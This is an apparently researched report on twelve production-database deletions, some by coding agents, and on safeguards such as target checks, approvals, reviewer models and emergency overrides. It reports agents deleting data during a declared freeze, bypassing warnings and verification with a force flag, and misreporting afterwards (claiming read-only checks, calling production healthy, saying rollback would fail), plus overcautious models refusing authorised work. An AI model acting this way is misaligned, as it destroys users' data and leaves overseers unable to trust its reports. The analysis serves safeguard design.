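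In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. SaaStr explains that Replit's apps then used a single database for both development tests and live customer data, so the agent had no other database to confuse with the live one. The agent said its command was `npm run db:push`, in a message quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post that NDTV reproduces, and Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. The agent now reads production data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

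In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes how he lost the platform behind DataTalks.Club's online courses on 26 February 2026. He was adding a second website to the platform's Terraform set-up to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two apart. The state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete the duplicates.

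Grigorev copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current file with the old one. It then wrote that it couldn't continue deleting resources as before and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run the command, which deleted the production database, the network around it and the automatic snapshots.

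The case of the 87 dropped tables is the least documented. Madden's account is second-hand and covers only the request about one schema field, the `.env` file that pointed at production, and a warning that the agent bypassed.

The blogging company Wisp had lost its production database by July 2026. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a developer had left a `.env` file with full production credentials in a spare copy of the code. Claude Code, working in that copy, ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production address both as the database to inspect and as the shadow database, which Prisma empties. Just before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and nothing had changed.

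### Four Railway users

Four Railway users described similar accidents on the company's support forum, and none of them mentioned an agent. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, jersonch1 (2026) describes setting up a demo version of an app that a salon business in Peru relied on. The user copied the production database's address instead of the demo database's, ran `prisma migrate reset --force`, and then ran a script that filled the emptied database with demo data.

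The other three ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address in the shadow-database field. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) describes the loss of about nine months of task records. In *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) and *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), the command dropped every table.

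### GitLab and Atlassian

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an engineer repairing the link between two database servers. The primary served customers, and the secondary held a copy in case the primary failed. To restart the copying, the engineer had to empty the data folder on the secondary, but ran the delete command while logged in to the primary. They stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

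In April 2022, Atlassian wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' Jira and Confluence sites, which companies use to track projects and share documents. The team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to. In 23 minutes, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

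### The twelve deletions compared

| Deletion | What set the target | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | A volume identifier | Probably mistaken, and also unauthorised |
| Prisma, July 2026 | An address in the shadow-database field | Mistaken about the target or the command's effect |
| Replit, 2025 | The app's only database | Unauthorised |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | A Terraform state file | Mistaken |
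| 87 tables | An inherited `.env` file | Probably mistaken |
| Wisp, 2026 | A variable holding the production address | Mistaken about the command's effect |
| Railway user, reset | A pasted address | Mistaken |
| Railway users, shadow database (3) | An address in the shadow-database field | Mistaken about the target or the command's effect |
| GitLab, 2017 | The server the engineer was logged in to | Mistaken |
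| Atlassian, 2022 | A list of identifiers | Mistaken |

The next table assumes that each safeguard was in place and worked as designed. The target check compares only environments, and "fixed target" means target binding. The approver sees the resolved target and the effect of the call, and the narrow credential covers only what the task needed. The last column shows what actually happened.

| Deletion | Target check | Fixed target | Approval | Narrow credential | Data recovered |
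|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably | No | Probably | Only if it limits operations | Yes |
| Prisma, July 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Probably | No | Mostly |
| Replit | No | Yes, with a second database | Probably | Yes, with a second database | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | No | Yes | Probably | Yes, with a separate account | Yes |
| 87 tables | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not stated |
| Wisp | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not stated |
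| Railway user, reset | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Railway users, shadow database | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| GitLab | No | Probably | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Atlassian | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The target check and the fixed target would each have stopped the Lemos deletion, in which a test setting held the live database's address. The agent's task concerned local test data, so its expected target would not have matched the live database.

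The fixed target does best, partly because the comparison assumes that someone foresaw the task, built a tool for it and chose the right resource. At GitLab, the procedure for rebuilding the secondary was manual and poorly documented, and the engineers were improvising late at night. A script that could rebuild only the secondary would have prevented the accident if they had had one and trusted it. The PocketOS agent would have bypassed such a tool with `curl`, as it bypassed Railway's.

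### Callers that knew they were using production

The Wisp agent evidently knew which database it was using, because it passed the address in a variable named `PROD` and then wrote about the health of "Prod". But it was wrong about what the command would do. If a tool had required the agent to name the expected environment, it would have entered `production` and passed the check, and Prisma would still have emptied the database.

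Wisp blames the stray `.env` file and argues that without it the same command would have hit a local database. This doesn't quite fit the command, which named `$PROD`, so without the file it would more likely have failed because it had no address. Either way, removing the production credentials or using a read-only login would have prevented the loss.

A different target check would also have worked. Before emptying the shadow database, Prisma could require a label such as `scratch` and refuse any database without one. Rails does something similar with its protected environments. The caller wouldn't need to supply an expected value, so this check would have stopped all five shadow-database deletions, whatever the callers believed. For Wisp, comparing the two addresses in the command would have been enough, because they were the same.

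Prisma's August 2025 guard against agents would have stopped none of the six deletions whose Prisma command is known. Five used `migrate diff`, which the guard didn't cover. In the sixth, jersonch1 ran the reset with Prisma 5.7.0, which was released before the guard.

### Wrong resource in the right environment

Checking the target environment would not have stopped three of the failures, because the caller was already in the right environment. Both of GitLab's database servers were in production. Atlassian meant to delete apps in production. At DataTalks.Club, the duplicates and the originals were in the same AWS account, so even Terraform's list of allowed accounts would have allowed the deletion.

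These cases need a more specific check. Atlassian's would have been the simplest: the API could have required the caller to state whether it was deleting an app or a site, and all 883 calls would then have failed. A separate call that deletes only apps, or a login without permission to delete sites, would also have stopped them. In its follow-up, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services allowed to make such deletions.

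A tired engineer couldn't tell from the names `db1` and `db2` which of GitLab's servers was live. A cleanup script could have refused to run on a server that was still accepting customers' changes. At DataTalks.Club, the check would have had to compare the resources in the state file with a list of those created that evening. Limiting a credential to one of these two sets would have been hard, because Terraform had created both from the same configuration.

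Checking a database's name doesn't help if the production and demo databases have the same name. Two of the Railway users gave their production database's name, which was `railway` in both cases. If jersonch1's demo database had the same default name, a tool that compared only names would have accepted production as the demo database. The "yes" in the table therefore assumes that the host keeps a separate label for each environment.

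Replit had a more basic problem because development and production shared one database. Any label on that database would have been wrong for one of its two uses. If the label had been `production` and the agent had expected `development`, the check would have refused the destructive command but also every legitimate change during development, so a target check is useful only after the environments have been separated.

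### Approvals that missed the error

At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev could have stopped the agent when it proposed `terraform destroy`, but he saw its reasons for using the command, not a list of what it would delete. About an hour earlier, he had stopped the agent after seeing a list of resources that Terraform was creating. He would probably have done the same if he had seen his production database on a list of resources to be deleted, which is why the table has "probably".

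Atlassian had more formal controls, and the wrong identifiers passed all of them. The reviewers checked which part of the API the script called and how, but didn't look up the identifiers. The test in staging couldn't reveal the error because the identifiers didn't exist there. The team then ran the script on 30 production sites without trouble, because it had obtained the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding. An approval request that showed what the full list of identifiers referred to would have read "Delete 883 entire sites", and it's hard to imagine a reviewer agreeing to that.

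It is less clear whether a colleague's confirmation would have stopped the GitLab failure. The plan called for emptying a data folder, so the colleague would have expected the request and, after hours of dealing with an overloaded database, might not have noticed the word "primary" in it.

The entries in the table apply only to the recorded call, and an agent that was refused there might have tried another route. In three of the agent cases, the destructive call came after the agent had already met an obstacle. The PocketOS agent had met a credential mismatch, the agent at DataTalks.Club had failed to delete resources one at a time, and the agent that dropped 87 tables had received a warning.

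### Recovery that depended on luck

Most of the known outcomes in the last column are recoveries, but a recovery doesn't show that the planned safeguards worked. GitLab's daily backups had been failing because the backup program was too old for the database, and nobody noticed because the mail system rejected the error messages. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours before the data loss to get fresher data for staging. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. It still lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

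Grigorev's snapshots had disappeared with his database. AWS found one that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Masad could offer Lemkin a one-click restore, according to The Stack, though the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

Railway restored the PocketOS data but refused to restore the four forum users' data. It told jersonch1 in an automated reply that it held no copies beyond the backups users set up themselves, and jersonch1 had not set any up. The delay on deleting volumes didn't help these users because none of them had deleted a volume.

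GitLab nevertheless concluded that recovery deserved most of its effort. It planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using, but it rejected blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safer version of `rm` would protect against one kind of accident but wouldn't help with a corrupted disk. This is the best argument for putting recovery first, and it applies just as well to agents. Recovery requires tested backups, though. Grigorev now has a program that restores the previous night's backup every day and runs a query on it.

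Atlassian had working backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had prepared to restore only one site at a time, and some customers waited 14 days for their sites to be restored. A soft delete would have shortened the wait considerably, and Atlassian has since begun to build one.

### What the cases show about judgement

The tables have no column for the caller's judgement because it failed in every case. A list of accidents necessarily leaves out the cases where judgement worked, because nobody writes a post-mortem when an agent notices that an address belongs to production and stops before deleting anything.

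Several of the failures were ordinary oversights that the caller, whether a person or an agent, could easily have caught. The GitLab engineer could have checked the server's name, and the agent at DataTalks.Club could have read the state file before running `terraform destroy`. The Wisp agent would have needed to know how Prisma uses a shadow database, which Prisma's documentation explains.

In the DataTalks.Club case, Claude advised keeping the two websites separate, which would probably have prevented the deletion, but Grigorev overruled the advice to save a few dollars.

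### How often agents cause lasting damage

The twelve cases can't show how rare such accidents are. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving a rate in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 coding sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,639 public software projects. A language model searched the logs for occasions when the developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

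In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but damaged nothing. Another 1,361 episodes involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

That is about one such episode per 1,870 sessions. If the rate held elsewhere, a company whose developers ran 500 sessions a day would have one about every four days. Not all would be deletions, let alone deletions in production.

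Most of the 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work, or downgrading packages the project depended on. A target check based on the agent's own assumption would have done little to prevent these, because the agents weren't confusing one target with another. Approval or narrower permissions would have been more likely to stop them. Among the twelve deletions above, only Replit's clearly involved crossing an explicit limit. Perhaps people are more likely to write publicly about a wiped database than about an unwanted release, but 11 episodes are too few to tell.

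The figure of 11 is uncertain. When experts checked a random sample of 100 episodes, the model had assigned the right severity in only 64% of them, and the experts initially agreed with each other in 71%. A sample of 100 would usually contain none of the 11 worst episodes, so the check barely tested the most severe label. If just 1% of the 1,361 "easily reversed" episodes were actually hard to reverse, the true number would be more than twice as high.

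The sessions also came from developers who had published their logs. Tang and colleagues note that private projects and companies' internal work are underrepresented, and those are probably where most valuable production databases are. The study also missed any damage that the developer didn't mention to the agent, and a developer who finds an empty database may well call the hosting company instead.

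Command-line agents caused 7.8% of their damage outside the project, for example in deployed systems, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the broader work that developers give command-line agents. The overall rate of complaints fell during the study, but a growing share of complaints involved violations of explicit instructions.

### The limits of incident reports

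Nearly everything known about the twelve deletions comes from the people and companies involved. Crane was angry with Railway, Wisp's article promotes its publishing software, and Madden was introducing a new version of Prisma. GitLab and Atlassian were writing to customers they wanted to keep, though both published embarrassing details. The accounts may be accurate despite these motives, but readers can rarely check what was left out.

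It is also unknown how many calls went well. Five of the twelve deletions went through Prisma's shadow-database field. The field may be unusually dangerous, or the count may reflect that many people use Prisma and that Railway's support forum is public. Comparing the field with pasted addresses, for example, would require knowing how often people use each without harm. The safeguards also can't be ranked by how many accidents they have prevented, because a refused call leaves no incident to report.

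An agent's explanation of its own error is poor evidence of the cause. This applies to both the PocketOS agent and the Replit agent, which wrote that it had "panicked". Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the Replit agent told him about the deletion.

Wisp's investigation produced better evidence. The company found the command, timestamped 14:32:39, in the session logs that Claude Code saves on the developer's machine. The oldest user account in the emptied database was created 72 seconds later. The database's internal records also showed that its tables were new, so something had dropped and recreated them instead of deleting their rows. The agent wrote its note about read-only checks before the call, so hindsight can't have shaped it, but the note still may not reflect what produced the command.

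Hosting companies could supply some of the missing data. Railway could count the deletion requests its API receives and, now that the API has a waiting period, the deletions that users cancel. Publishing both numbers would give a rough rate of regretted deletions, including those nobody posts about.

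## What strict target checks cost

A strict check refuses some operations that somebody needs, perhaps because a colleague has renamed a database or the settings are out of date. If this happens often, people may switch the check off. Counting the deletions cancelled during a waiting period would show how often the wait prevents harm, but not how often a safeguard blocks needed operations.

### Two rates that belong together

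Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measures a check by two rates:

- invalid-commit rate = P(the action runs | the action is invalid)
- valid retention = P(the action runs | the action is valid)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 destructive calls, of which 40 have the wrong target and 960 are fine:

| Check (invented figures) | Invalid calls let through | Valid calls retained |
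|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 (100%) | 960 of 960 (100%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 960 (0%) |
| Strict | 0 of 40 (0%) | 720 of 960 (75%) |
| More selective | 2 of 40 (5%) | 950 of 960 (99%) |

The strict check prevents two more harmful calls than the selective one, but it also refuses 230 more valid calls. Both rates are needed to compare the checks, because refusing every call would match the strict check and beat the selective one on the first rate while stopping all useful work.

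Shu trained a model to decide which of an agent's actions to allow, and the model learned to refuse everything. No attack on the agent succeeded, but the agent completed only 35% of its tasks, compared with 81% without the model.

The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how rare invalid calls are. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is invalid, and a check refuses every invalid call but also 1% of valid ones. In 100,000 calls, it refuses 100 invalid calls and 999 valid ones. About ten in eleven refusals are then wrong, which gives users reason to distrust them.

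Some checks flag far more than 1% of harmless runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The paper recommends using such rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block actions.

### ShiftGuard

The simplest strict rule for a check just before a deletion is to refuse if anything has changed since the agent planned it, but many changes are harmless. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built a test called ShiftGuard to measure how well checks distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

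ShiftGuard covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or revoking a user's role, and pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. Then either the snapshot fails validation, which is the harmful change, or someone updates an audit field, which is the harmless one. Both changes raise the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18, so a check on the version number blocks the release either way. A check on whether the snapshot still qualifies for release blocks it only after the harmful change.

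Zheng and colleagues first used a simulator, and later ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database. These are the two rates there, calculated from their results for each type of change:

| What the check compares | Invalid actions let through | Valid actions retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,600 of 1,600 | 1,920 of 1,920 |
| Whether anything in the system changed | 0 of 1,600 | 320 of 1,920 (17%) |
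| The resource's version | 0 of 1,600 | 640 of 1,920 (33%) |
| The facts that matter | 0 of 1,600 | 1,920 of 1,920 |

The 33% depends heavily on the design of the test. The valid cases included 1,600 harmless changes, and Zheng and colleagues designed 1,280 of them to alter the version. In a separate test, other programs changed the data at random moments. The version check wrongly refused 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of those programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At the 70% share, shortening the agent's pause before acting from 0.3 to 0.05 seconds cut wrong refusals to 2.5%. A person's approval may take minutes, so a version check after it could refuse far more often on a busy system.

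The check on facts has a different weakness, which is that it covers only the facts somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that weren't on the list, and the check let all of them through every time. In one, another job started using a file after the agent had read that nothing used it. The version check refuses more valid work, but it stopped three of the five hazards because those changed the resource's own record.

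When the agent supplied the expected version, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. When the software recorded the version itself, no decisions led to an unsafe change, and the agents safely completed slightly more work.

The refusal message affected how often agents retried. They retried after 48.2% of correct refusals when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The message can safely reveal the condition, unlike the real environment in a target-confirmation error, because the agent doesn't supply the condition as an argument.

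*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) reports a similar pattern for refunds, cloud repairs and purchases. Making the agent replan after any version change stopped all 126,000 invalid actions but also sent back all 84,000 valid ones. The paper's own method, which checks the relevant conditions instead, made no errors. But the 210,000 runs repeat only 15 cases, and developers had written out the conditions in advance.

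Both experiments show how a check responds to a given change, but not how often such changes happen in a company or how many important facts its engineers would forget to list. ShiftGuard used a real database but simulated infrastructure, so "deleting" a file only set a field in a table. Most of the proposed actions came from small open models, and the check and the program that scored it were written for the same tasks. An operator could get better figures by running a check for a month without letting it block anything, then asking someone to review what it would have refused.

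### The boundary-state study

Shu's own check, BSC-R, is similar to commit-time authorization. A single-use token covers the authorised action and the facts that justified it, and the check compares both again when the action runs.

Shu tested BSC-R on 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents with malicious text. A separate program changed the situation after most of the calls were authorised, leaving 4,403 calls invalid and 5,899 valid. BSC-R blocked all the invalid calls and allowed all the valid ones. Checking only at authorisation let through all 4,403 invalid calls, comparing only the action let through 2,665, and comparing only the state of the authorisation let through 1,719.

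The perfect score applies only to the kinds of change this test included. Shu had discarded an earlier version of the test because its validation was circular. On a broader set of scenarios by other researchers, BSC-R allowed all 700 harmless cases but also 25% of the 2,560 attacks. Most of those attacks depended on facts the token didn't include, such as where data had come from.

### Refusals by models

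Agents that rely on a model's judgement can also refuse authorised work. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unauthorised tasks that looked routine and authorised tasks that looked risky. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so a model needn't refuse as much as GPT-5.5 to be safe. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than refusal, and the tests used tools simulated by another language model.

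Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces permission prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. A slower second review of the flagged actions cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

An outside test gave much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of the test, reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. The test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which makes it harder than ordinary work but quite similar to choosing between staging and production.

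### Whether users switch checks off

The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these figures while promoting auto mode as the alternative.

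These users were avoiding prompts, which constantly interrupt valid work. A target check interrupts only when the target doesn't match, so people have less reason to disable it. Prompts may also give less protection, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Still, the figures suggest that many developers will remove a safeguard if it interrupts them often enough.

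The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. About 10% of its sessions then included a refusal. This figure doesn't separate correct refusals from wrong ones, so it can't show that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of that.

None of these studies followed a team that introduced a strict target check to see whether it kept the check.

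### Recovery, renaming and emergencies

A fixed target causes the most trouble when the right target changes. Suppose a run record describes a staging database by its name, its unique identifier or its environment label:

| What happened to the database | Check on the name | Check on the identifier | Check on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague renamed it | Refuses | Passes | Passes |
| The team rebuilt it on a new server under the same name | Passes | Refuses | Passes if someone labelled the new copy |
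| A colleague replaced it with an unrelated staging database of the same name | Passes wrongly | Refuses | Passes wrongly |

An early version of Shu's BSC-R compared the identifiers of authorisation records, so it refused valid actions when another system recreated an equivalent record with a new identifier. Shu fixed this by comparing what the records allowed instead. For a database, it is safer for whoever moves it to update the run record too, with the usual review.

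Disaster recovery may change every target at once. If a company loses its data centre and restores production in a new project, tools bound to the old project can't reach the new one. Labels may also be wrong if the data comes from a staging copy, as GitLab's did.

A team can prepare for this by writing run records for an empty recovery environment and rehearsing with them. Most recovery work creates or copies data, so a check on destructive calls shouldn't slow it much. The restore tool can also refuse any target that already contains data, which prevents it from overwriting the last surviving copy.

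Emergencies are harder to prepare for. Suppose a company discovers at 03:00 that a storage bucket is exposing customers' files. Deleting the public copies would be the fastest fix, but the deletion tool is set to work only on staging, and the colleague who reviews its settings is asleep. Waiting until morning could do more harm than the check prevents.

### An override that keeps the protection

A common solution is a force flag, such as `--force`, that skips the check, but agents can add it too. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped verification. The consent variable for Prisma's reset command has the same weakness, since the agent sets it.

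A safer override is a separate program for people, which the agent's tool server doesn't offer:

```
emergency_delete(target_id, reason):
    person = whoever signed in with a personal security key
    if person is not on the emergency list: refuse
    write person, target_id, reason and time to the log
    pass = permission to delete target_id only,
           once, within 30 minutes
    show the person the resolved target and the effect
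    if the person confirms:
        delete target_id, using pass and the emergency login
```

The program changes which target is allowed, but still checks that the deletion reaches that target.

| | Force flag | Separate override |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any caller, including the agent | A few named people |
| Credential | The one the caller already has | A separate one that the agent can't read |
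| What it permits | Whatever the call happens to reach | One deletion of one target |
| When it ends | When someone removes it from the script | After one use or 30 minutes |
| Record | Perhaps a line in the command history | A log the caller can't edit |

The login and the log need to work even when production is down, so they shouldn't depend on production. The operator can also use the log to adjust the check. For example, if people use the override every week for the same renamed database, the run record is out of date.

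Claude Code has parts of this design. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a person has to leave the mode or run the command themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on the mode that skips prompts. Whoever starts the program can still turn that mode on with an option, so the mode is closer to a force flag.

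### Rare deletions and unattended jobs

People who favour strict checks argue that destructive calls are rare and mistakes do a lot of damage, so some friction is acceptable. Suppose each wrong refusal takes ten minutes to sort out and each wrong deletion takes 100 hours to repair. The 999 wrong refusals in the earlier example would take about 167 hours to sort out. The check would save time overall if two of the 100 calls it correctly stopped would have caused that much damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

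Supporters of unattended automation object that this calculation assumes someone is there to spend the ten minutes. A job that stops at 02:00 may wait until 09:00, along with any jobs that depend on it. Even if a check wrongly blocks only 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, a run with 500 checked actions has an 87% chance of at least one wrong block. Auto mode therefore lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

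A recurring job has the same target every night, so fixing that target should rarely cause a refusal. When it does, something has probably changed, and the job can skip that deletion, finish the rest of its work and report what it skipped. Leaving some test data in place until morning usually uses only a little extra storage. If waiting would be harmful, for example because a full disk would stop a live service, the operator can authorise a narrow deletion in advance, such as log files more than 30 days old.

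An agent with a new task and nobody watching is a harder case. Nobody has fixed its target in advance, so a strict check is more likely to refuse valid work, but a wrong deletion could also go unnoticed for hours. A soft delete with a long enough waiting period would let the agent carry on and give someone time to restore the data.
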